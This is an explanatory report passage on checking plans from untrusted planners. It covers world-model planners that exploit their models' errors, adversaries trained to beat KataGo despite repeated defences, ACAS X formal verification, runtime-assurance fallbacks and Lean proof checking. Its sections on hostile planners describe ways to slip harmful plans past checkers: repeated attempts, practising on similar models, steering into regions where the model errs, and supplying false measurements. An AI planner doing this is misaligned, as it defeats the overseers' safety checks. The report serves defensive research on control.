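| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
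| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with heavy losses, and the gain was statistically significant in five. On Wall with DINO-WM, it nearly doubled the success of the cross-entropy method, which would have reached only 0.56 even if stopped at its best round. The check added 0.2 per cent to planning time on Wall and 3.1 per cent on Cube. In the six combinations with little or no loss, it brought no significant gain and several success rates fell, so Tian and colleagues recommend not using it with those planners. About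 50 problems were enough to tell which group a planner belonged to.

The worst losses were on Wall, and Tian and colleagues traced them to a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the position labels record only one. The model learned both rates and so underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position. Its error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data had the same fault in their labels. The planner then favoured actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues corrected the labels and retrained the model, the cross-entropy method reached 0.82 with no check. The round-trip check reached 0.76 without anyone having to know about the fault.

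Better average accuracy doesn't always help. Tian and colleagues cut the released TwoRoom model's error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012 by recalculating some of its internal statistics, but the share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose rose slightly, from 7 to 10 per cent. In the error bound, *ε* had fallen for typical steps but not for the steps that the planner chose.

Robots often plan again after seeing what their first actions did. With a second plan allowed and each search limited to 10 rounds, the cross-entropy method solved 88% of the Wall problems without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, where the searches were longer, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. An agent that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can try again, but replanning doesn't help after an irreversible mistake, such as driving a lorry into a river.

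### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) called planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". One of their examples was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a model on the reactor's past behaviour and had a planner search for valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly, the reactor did not behave as predicted, and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kilopascals. This happened because the planner had found settings for which the model's predictions were wrong, not because it was searching for high pressure.

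Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, also argued that planners exploit learned models by finding adversarial examples. To avoid this, they dropped the separate search and trained a generative model on whole trajectories, so that planning becomes much like sampling from that model.

A more common remedy is to keep the search and make it cautious. Developers train several models on the same data, which together form an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that they are guessing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the general form as

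*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *λu*(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the predicted reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *u* is the uncertainty and *λ* sets how much it counts. A method called MOPO, from 2020, works this way. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), *u* is typically the largest standard deviation among the ensemble's predictions. MOReL, from the same year, instead builds a pessimistic version of the world that discourages the planner from leaving familiar regions.

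Penalties like these can be useful for training robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses ensemble disagreement to train controllers for real robots from recorded data without letting them rely too heavily on uncertain predictions. However, in experiments with a simulated walking robot, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between predicted and simulated reward but also lowered the predicted reward.

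An ensemble doesn't stop every planner from exploiting the model. Boney and colleagues tried two planners on an ensemble for Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. The one that followed the direction of steepest improvement failed completely, and its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. It worked once they added a penalty for trajectories unlike those in past experience. On Cartpole, a simpler balancing task, neither planner exploited the model and the penalty made no noticeable difference. Boney and colleagues recognised that the network used for the penalty would have its own weaknesses, but argued that planning would not exploit them, because of how the network represents which trajectories are familiar.

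Tian and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five models on Wall and penalised disagreement between them. Success rose from 0.39 to 0.61, well short of the 0.76 with the round-trip check. One likely reason is that models trained on the same faulty labels tend to make the same mistakes, which a disagreement penalty can't detect.

In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) found that penalising uncertainty raised a simulated robot's collision rate from 26 to 34 per cent as it crossed an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. This happened because the model was uncertain in different places from those where collisions happened. The penalty steered the robot towards predictable areas, some of which were narrow and close to obstacles. With the same model and planner, a penalty based on the distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1 per cent. Wang limits the claim to settings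 where the robot can't see everything relevant and where failure is abrupt. He writes that uncertainty penalties work better in simpler settings.

*WOMBET* (2026), a method for transferring experience between tasks, proves that planning with an uncertainty penalty maximises a lower bound on the real reward, provided that the ensemble's uncertainty is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. This condition is containment again, and disagreement among models cannot establish that it holds, as the Wall labels illustrate.

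Other researchers change how the model learns. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) generates extra training data suited to a planner that follows the direction of steepest improvement. With this training, the planner matched or outperformed the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains models to compare the action taken with alternatives, and reports that this reduces planning errors.

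No amount of training is likely to remove such errors altogether. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite and that the planner can vary its policy continuously. It proves that every imperfect model is then exploitable, unless all policies score equally in the model or in reality, or the model ranks every pair of policies correctly. The result holds even if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies.

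An exploitable pair may differ by a trivial amount, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before large reversals become possible. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are never off by more than 0.001 in total. Then, if the planner looks no more than about ten steps ahead, one option can't score more than 0.1 higher than another in the model and more than 0.1 lower in reality. The guarantee doesn't cover planners that look further ahead. As with the error bound in the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, a low average error in testing doesn't establish the limit on error that this guarantee requires.

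### From an optimising planner to a hostile one

The cross-entropy method has no harmful aim, but in several of the thirteen combinations its sampling, scoring and refitting moved it from plans that worked to plans that the model scored too highly. The assumption that the model's errors are non-adversarial fails in those settings, because the search itself leads the planner to them. The assumption is a reasonable approximation in the six combinations with small losses, provided the planner keeps pursuing the same goal.

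Those six results offer little reassurance about a planner with another goal. The cross-entropy method lost none of the PointMaze problems that it solved, so its search for the goal never ended in an overrated plan. A hostile planner would search for overrated plans directly, and they may exist where a search for the goal doesn't reach. But a planner that wanted a particular harmful outcome would have a harder task in one respect, since it would also have to know what its plan would really do. The cross-entropy method found the Wall error without any knowledge of the simulator, because the error happened to make bad plans look good.

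The failures in these experiments were also easy to see afterward. An agent stopped in the wrong room, or a cube landed in the wrong place. The model gave no useful warning beforehand, but nobody was trying to hide the result. The reactor case shows that the same process can break a safety limit, and a hostile planner could also prefer harms that people notice late or not at all.

A firm that receives finished plans from an untrusted planner would also have to use the round-trip check differently. In the experiments, the check is part of the planner's own search and steers it away from bad plans by changing how it ranks candidates for the same problem. Tian and colleagues argue that the check therefore doesn't need to recognise a bad plan. But the firm can't control how the planner ranks candidates, so it would have to compute the mismatch itself and reject any plan whose mismatch exceeds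 some limit. A check that improves a ranking may be a poor basis for accepting or rejecting single plans.

Even with a cooperative planner and the check in place, the success rate on Wall fell from 0.76 after 30 rounds of search to 0.65 after 60. Without the check, 60 rounds gave a success rate of only 0.28. The planner was already minimising the mismatch along with the predicted cost, so the decline suggests that a long enough search finds plans that score well on both but still fail.

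Tian and colleagues note that attacks designed against particular image-recognition defences have defeated them, but they did not test the round-trip check against a planner built to defeat it. Such a test would have to continue after the first repair. Researchers did this with Go programs, training new opponents against each improved defence.

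## Adversaries trained to beat superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A Go program doesn't need to learn a world model, because the rules determine exactly how each move changes the board. But it can still misjudge who is winning, since no computer can follow every line of play to the end. An opponent can exploit only the program's judgement of positions, and researchers have measured how much an opponent can gain this way.

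The researchers chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations and applies the network to the positions it reaches. This search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself, which would have exploited obvious weaknesses, so one might expect few to remain.

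### Practice against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It couldn't see the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position. Anyone who can run their own copy of a program has at least this much access.

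The adversary's network started out random, and its first opponent was a weak early version of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Whenever it won often enough, Wang and colleagues gave it a stronger opponent, moving through later versions of KataGo and then to the final version with more search.

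Training took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Wang and colleagues put this at 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later put it at 10 per cent in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 at ten million, where a single move can take more than an hour.

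Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions in which KataGo wrongly evaluates a large group of its own stones as safe, a mistake that human players easily avoid. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before KataGo lost the group. As with the robot plans that failed despite a low predicted cost, the predictor's figures gave no useful warning.

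Ordinary use had not revealed the weakness either. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it. After the adversary found it, a Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

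By contrast, the best human player needed a head start to win by playing well. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, beat KataGo by two games to one with a head start of two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Some analysts had thought he might need six. Shin chose two because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reported after the first game in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. The handicaps aren't strictly comparable because the two matchups used different versions of KataGo. Still, it is remarkable that a weaker player who knew about the flaw could give a program of this kind a nine-stone head start, when Shin asked for two stones himself.

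### Three repairs and a new search against each

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from the kind of position the adversary exploited. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the repaired program, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against repaired versions. The retrained adversary used a variation of the same method and won 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

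Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others more thoroughly. They tested each defence against the original adversary and against one trained to beat that defence.

The first defence was part of KataGo's own training, which by December 2023 had included a year of practice from the dangerous positions. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but new adversaries beat it, one of them by exploiting a quite different mistake. KataGo's developer then added positions from the new attacks to the practice games, but Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that beat the updated program.

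The second defence automated this exchange. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had practised against, but it still lost to the adversary from the ninth round and to others trained separately. The defence also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the original, undefended KataGo beat it in 66 per cent of games with equal search.

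For the third, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo and most similar programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge groups that stretch across it. The new program used a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, although it had never played a program of this type. After retraining, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

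| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's wins | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
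| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467 per cent figure looks high because the transformer program was trained for only 563 GPU-days. The adversary's total includes the compute used to train the original adversary, and retraining it took only about 410 more GPU-days.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. No new adversary matched the original one's 97 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits, and most did worse as KataGo searched more. But most of the new attacks used the same general weakness in a slightly different form. The differences are subtle to a human player, who can find the right response about equally easily in each case. The programs had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea, much as if the haulage firm had corrected the bridges that had already failed and left similar ones nearby.

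### Work since 2024

Later research has mostly tested defences against the original adversary. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024, revised 2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and trained it on a million human games. They then played it against the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained the dangerous pattern. The adversary won 24 per cent of these 720 games, compared with 70 per cent against a purely convolutional network. This is good evidence that the mixed network handles such positions better. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and all three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested had also looked good before new adversaries were trained against them.

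KataGo moved to transformers in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary strength. There seems to be no published test of the new networks against a freshly trained adversary, so their worst-case performance is an open question.

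The gap between ordinary and worst-case performance also appears outside Go. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. A fixed program that had learned by playing with copies of itself scored 240 when paired with a copy, but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The training method is designed to keep the partner from simply sabotaging the game, so the low score reflects play that the fixed program could not cope with.

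### What a failed attack can establish

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in a way that helps to describe what testers have learned when they attack a predictor and find nothing. Let *C*(*w*) be the least computation any training method would need to produce an adversary that beats a given program in at least a share *w* of games while using no more search per move than the program does. The program is robust if *C*(*w*) is large.

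An attack that succeeds at cost *c* proves that *C*(*w*) is at most *c*, but a failed attack at that cost doesn't prove that *C*(*w*) is higher, because another method might have succeeded for less. Experiments can therefore only lower the estimate. Even without an experiment, *C*(0.5) is at most the program's training cost, because repeating that training would produce an equal opponent, which would win half the time.

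One of the adversaries trained separately against the nine-round defence stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days and won 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Testers who had run only that attack would have concluded that the defence worked. But the ninth-round adversary, with far more training and a different starting point, won 59 per cent against the same program at the same setting. It also beat the programs that the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight had been meant to beat but had done badly against. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those earlier adversaries had got stuck in training, and that their opponents had not been especially robust.

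Playing more games doesn't solve this problem. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against the repaired KataGo, which is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Another thousand games would narrow that range for the original adversary but give no information about the retrained one, which won nearly half its games even though KataGo was searching far more.

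The same reasoning applies to any fixed predictor, including the world model in a plan checker. Its average accuracy is poor evidence of how it performs in the worst case, and any repair has to be tested by a search for attacks that begins after the repair is in place. Such a search can take a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, and Tseng and colleagues see attacks that need less computation as one route to better defences.

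### How a plan checker differs from a Go program

A plan checker can reject a plan, whereas KataGo has to make a move in every position. If the haulage firm keeps its lorries to surveyed roads, for example, a hostile planner can exploit only the model's errors about those roads. But the firm couldn't rely on the model's own confidence to decide which plans to reject. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the games it lost, so a rule based on its uncertainty would not have helped. The firm has to base the limits on something else, such as a record of which roads the surveyors visited.

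A real planner may also have much less practice than the Go adversary, which could consult a frozen copy of KataGo without limit and learned for certain after each game whether it had won. The firm's planner might get ten verdicts a day from a checker it can't copy, and never find out what a rejected route would have done. The firm could also keep changing the checker. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go, updating the Go program while an adversary is still trying to learn its weaknesses.

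Keeping the checker secret from the planner gives only limited protection, though. The original adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never practised against. If a planner had a 3.5 per cent chance of getting a harmful plan past an unfamiliar checker, ten independent attempts would give it a 30 per cent chance of at least one success. It might also practise on a similar model, since different firms' maps could easily share the same mistakes.

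In other respects Go favours the defender. The adversary has only a limited set of legal moves, and a program need not, in principle, give up ordinary playing strength to avoid disasters. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in messier settings. A plan checker built only from a learned predictor would probably also be hard to make robust.

A checker can also use proofs, and one of the Go repairs worked in a similar way. Before the adversary described above, Wang and colleagues trained another with only 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search by getting the program to end the game too early. They fixed this without more training, by adding a rule that KataGo could not end the game until its only remaining moves lay in territory that an exact calculation showed to be safe. The first adversary then lost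 all 1,000 of its games. Wang and colleagues trained the second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, and it never won by causing an early ending. The rule prevented that mistake against every opponent, but it did not prevent the different mistake that the second adversary found.

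## Aircraft collision avoidance checked against worst-case flight paths

The rule that stopped KataGo from ending games too early worked against every opponent because it relied on an exact calculation. Aviation engineers have similarly used exact calculations to check the advice pilots receive when two aircraft are about to collide. Their model lets the pilot fly any path within certain limits, and they try to prove that none of these paths ends in a collision.

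Large passenger aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started developing it in the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions, and later began work on a replacement, ACAS X. The newer system has 16 main advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more". In plan-checking terms, the advisory is the plan. The safety specification is that there is never a near mid-air collision, in which the other aircraft, known as the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

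### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The designers of ACAS X started with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each situation that could follow each action. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) explains that the model estimates how likely the two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. A near collision carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one, since needless alerts disturb pilots. A computer then calculated the expected score of every advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a table. During a flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest entries in the table and picks the advisory with the best score, after some adjustments for things like closeness to the ground.

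If ACAS X were penalized 10,000 points for a near collision and one point for an advisory (the numbers are made up), it would issue an advisory only if doing so lowered the chance of a near collision by more than one in 10,000. This is a sensible trade-off if intruders behave like ordinary traffic, but the probabilities don't apply to an intruder that chooses its course to defeat the system.

### A proof about every permitted flight

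Jeannin and colleagues worked with the ACAS X developers but built a separate model without probabilities. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) contains the fullest version. The model is "hybrid" because it combines sudden events, such as a new advisory, with the continuous motion of aircraft.

In the model, only the pilot's vertical flying is nondeterministic. After an advisory, the pilot may take up to five seconds to react, and in that time may accelerate up or down within a set limit, typically a third of the acceleration of gravity, *g*. The pilot must then accelerate towards the advised vertical speed at *g*/4 or more, and may overshoot it. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the pilot's aircraft does not turn, and ACAS X has the exact positions of both aircraft.

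Even this much freedom allows infinitely many flight paths, so nobody could simulate them all. But for an advisory to climb, the lowest permitted path comes from complying as weakly as the rules allow, and every other permitted path stays on or above it. If the pilot reacts at once, the height of this lowest path after *t* seconds is

*H*(*t*) = *vt* + *at*²/2 until the aircraft reaches the advised speed *v*\*, and

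*H*(*t*) = *v*\**t* − (*v*\* − *v*)²/(2*a*) afterwards.

Here *v* is the vertical speed at the start and *a* is *g*/4, with all speeds measured relative to the intruder. Let *r* be the horizontal distance between the aircraft, *c* the speed at which it shrinks, and *h* the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every future time *t*, either

|*r* − *ct*| > 500 feet, or *h* < *H*(*t*) − 100 feet.

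Whenever the two aircraft are close horizontally, the intruder is more than 100 feet below even the lowest path. For an advisory to descend, the intruder is instead more than 100 feet above even the highest path. To account for a reaction delay, each path starts with a period in which the pilot accelerates the wrong way.

Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to confirm that no near collision can happen in the model if every advisory satisfies this condition. They also derived an equivalent formula without the phrase "at every future time", so that checking an advisory takes only arithmetic. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the two formulas as a case study in transferring a safety proof from one version of a model to another.

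### One encounter

The proof covers advisories that satisfy the formula, so Jeannin and colleagues still had to check whether those in the ACAS X table did. In one case that failed, the two aircraft were flying towards each other, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet a second. The pilot's aircraft was climbing at 50 feet a second. The intruder was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. The table's advisory was "do not climb".

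A pilot who levels off at *g*/4 needs about six seconds and gains another 155 feet. The heights below are in feet above the pilot's starting altitude.

| Time | Horizontal distance | Intruder's height | Pilot's height with the advisory | Pilot's height without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4,000 ft | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 s | 1,840 ft | 600 | 155 | 600 |
| 19.4 s | 500 ft | 228 | 155 | 972 |
| 20.9 s | 240 ft | 155 | 155 | 1,045 |
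| 22.2 s | 0 ft | 89 | 155 | 1,111 |

Without an advisory, the two aircraft would have reached the same height after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart. Levelling off delayed this until they were only 240 feet apart. An advisory to keep climbing would have been safe, since the pilot's aircraft would have been at least 744 feet above the intruder whenever the two were within 500 feet horizontally.

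Jeannin and colleagues traced this case mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers started to improve it. The ACAS X team independently found a very similar encounter through simulation. Simulation can therefore find this kind of fault too, but the proof didn't require anyone to guess which encounters to simulate.

### Fifteen billion failures

The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 situations for which the table gives a score. A situation counted as a failure if the table's advisory broke the safety formula and another advisory would have satisfied it. About 15.2 billion situations, or 2.3 per cent, failed when pilots were assumed to react after three seconds, and 2.4 per cent failed when they were assumed to react immediately. The remaining situations therefore include some in which no advisory could be proved safe, such as when two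 aircraft were already too close to avoid each other.

Most of the failures were less alarming than the one above. The formula assumes the pilot will follow each advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary. The developers considered many of these cases false alarms. Jeannin and colleagues responded by proving a second condition, which allows an advisory to be unsafe by itself as long as a later one can still correct it. The number of failures then fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

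These remaining cases are possible points of no return. In one, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and coming down at 3,000 feet a minute. The table advised the pilot to keep descending at 2,000 feet a minute. The strongest descent ACAS X could advise later was 2,500, which was too slow to get away, but an immediate advisory to climb would have worked. Not every such case is dangerous, because the condition is stricter than necessary.

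A pass also does not mean that the advice is safe everywhere near that entry. In flight, most situations fall between the table's entries, and interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best one at any of the surrounding entries. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, but not a verification.

### An intruder that may interfere

These proofs assume an intruder that never changes course. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) model the encounter as a two-player game. The pilot chooses an acceleration, then the intruder chooses its own, which may make matters worse. They don't expect real intruders to attempt a collision, but the proof also covers confused pilots, who can make the same moves as malicious ones.

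The worst-case check still needs a limit on what the intruder can do. If the intruder could outmanoeuvre the pilot's aircraft, no strategy would guarantee an escape, so Cleaveland and colleagues limit the intruder's acceleration. This limit is easier to establish than an AI system's capability in a control test, because it depends largely on how the manufacturer built the aircraft.

The game proof is also weaker in one respect than the earlier proof, which covers every way of complying with a safe advisory. The game proof shows only that some manoeuvre will always avoid the intruder, and the pilot still has to fly it.

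### Acting only while a way back exists

A designer can keep an untrusted controller from passing a point of no return by letting it act only while a safe way back remains. The Simplex Architecture, an established design for such systems, hands control to a fallback controller when the untrusted one is about to cause an accident. In the traditional version, engineers must prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking the fallback controller's plans during operation. Its design repeats five steps.

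1. The untrusted controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback controller adds a series of commands that should lead from there to lasting safety, for example by having every aircraft fly in its own circle.
3. A decision module uses a model of the aircraft to predict what the whole series would do under every disturbance that the model allows.
4. If every predicted outcome is safe for all future time, the module stores the new series. If not, or if the calculation takes too long, it keeps the old one.
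5. The aircraft carries out the first command in the stored series.

The haulage firm could apply the same rule by letting its lorry pass a junction only if a checked route leads from there to a lay-by where it can stay. A backup policy has a similar role in the UK's Safeguarded AI programme.

The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a stored series of commands that would keep it safe indefinitely. After it executes the first command, the rest of the series is still safe, and the module replaces it only with another safe series. The same holds at every later step, so the system stays safe whatever commands either controller proposes, even if a controller is buggy or hostile.

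The proof holds only if the model is right. If a real aircraft turns more slowly than the model predicts, the stored recovery path may lead to a collision. The model needs to cover only the next command and the recovery, which is easier than predicting a whole mission. But the untrusted controller influences where each recovery would begin, so a hostile one could try to steer the aircraft into situations where the model is wrong.

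Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighter aircraft. The untrusted controller sent the aircraft straight across a circle, on course to meet in the middle. The fallback controller used neural networks based on a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. When only these networks were used to avoid collisions among three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module enforcing a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet.

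With fifteen aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, so the untrusted controller's route used almost all of the permitted margin. Nothing required the module to intervene earlier. A planner may go right up to whatever limit the checker enforces, so the limit itself has to include any margin for errors in the model.

The guarantee also covers only what the specification requires. A hostile controller could keep a safe distance from other aircraft and still fly to the wrong airport, or it could propose only unsafe commands and leave the aircraft circling. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the untrusted controller keeps full control if its commands always allow a return to safety and the other two components work as well as possible, but a hostile controller may not give such commands.

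### When reported positions are false

The decision module can allow for imperfect sensors. In a simulation with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues gave each position and velocity a small range of possible error and had the module check every value in that range, which took about 1.5 milliseconds. Sensor noise may well stay within such a range, but a false report can give any position for an aircraft.

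The proofs about ACAS X assume perfectly known positions. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, published in January 2025 by CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes two vulnerabilities in ACAS X's predecessor. One could make nonexistent aircraft appear on cockpit displays and might trigger unwanted advisories, while the other could switch advisories off. Upgrading to ACAS X or a newer transponder fixes the second, but CISA listed no remedy for the first. Researchers had shown that both were exploitable in a laboratory, but CISA thought exploitation elsewhere unlikely and knew of no case.

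False alerts can also happen without an attack. On 1 March 2025, several crews near Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings of aircraft that posed no real threat, a month after a collision there had killed 67 people. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* that the FAA and Senator Ted Cruz blamed counter-drone tests by the Secret Service and the Navy. According to Fortune (2025), Cruz said that the agencies had caused the alerts "inadvertently" and that their equipment used a frequency similar to that of TCAS, despite an earlier warning from the FAA. The Secret Service told Flying, an aviation magazine, that it had not tested such a system in the region that day. The FAA found that the Secret Service had operated its counter-drone system outside the agreed requirements, according to a letter published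 by House Transportation Committee Democrats.

A correct proof about climbing and descending would not have prevented these alerts, because it assumes that the reported positions are true. Someone has to verify them by other means.

### Which limits bind an opponent

The assumptions behind the ACAS X proofs hold for different reasons, and this matters more against a hostile opponent than against ordinary traffic.

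| Assumption | Why it usually holds | Could an opponent break it? |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder's acceleration stays below a maximum | Physical limits of the aircraft | No, if the maximum is right |
| The pilot complies within five seconds | Training | Yes, by ignoring the advisory |
| The intruder flies straight | Most aircraft do, most of the time | Yes, by manoeuvring |
| Reported positions are correct | Working sensors and honest signals | Yes, if it can influence the signals |

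A nondeterministic model allows any behavior within its limits, so a safety check against it holds whatever an opponent's aims or skill, as long as the opponent stays within those limits. The check doesn't protect against a hostile opponent who can break a limit that holds only because people normally cooperate.

Extra separation can cover position errors up to a known size, just as a margin on bridge strength can cover measurement errors, but it can't cover every possible lie. If any aircraft on the display might be imaginary and any real one might be missing, no advisory is provably safe. Likewise, if a firm checks an untrusted planner's routes using bridge measurements the planner supplied, a proof that covers every permitted value of those measurements would help little. The firm would need measurements from a source the planner cannot influence.

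## Proof checkers that receive proofs written by AI

A haulage firm that can't trust its planner's bridge measurements can still use a proof the planner wrote, because the firm can check the proof itself. Checking a proof doesn't require the long search and ingenuity that finding one may take. The planner could send a proof certificate with every route, as the UK's Safeguarded AI programme also envisages. Mathematicians already work this way with AI systems, which in 2026 produced hundreds of machine-checkable proofs and helped find several bugs in the software that checks them.

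### How a small program checks a large proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a check usually has too many steps for a person, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. If the firm used Lean, a check would have four steps.

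1. The firm writes a statement in Lean's language, such as "every bridge on this route has a limit of at least 26 tonnes", and defines the terms in it. One of those definitions is the map.
2. The planner looks for a proof in any way it likes. It can use tactics, which are programs that automate common kinds of argument.
3. The search produces a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's basic logical language.
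4. Lean's kernel, a small program that does nothing except check proof terms, goes through the record. It accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules and the whole argument establishes the firm's statement.

If a faulty tactic produces a faulty proof term, the kernel will reject it. Bugs in tactics therefore "do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole", according to The Lean Language Reference, the official manual. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this with cryptography, where a verifier checks certificates from a prover, and describe the shared design as "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search".

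A correct kernel never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that Lean's logic is consistent. The motives and ability of the proof's author therefore don't matter, as with a sound over-approximation.

### Proofs that nobody reads

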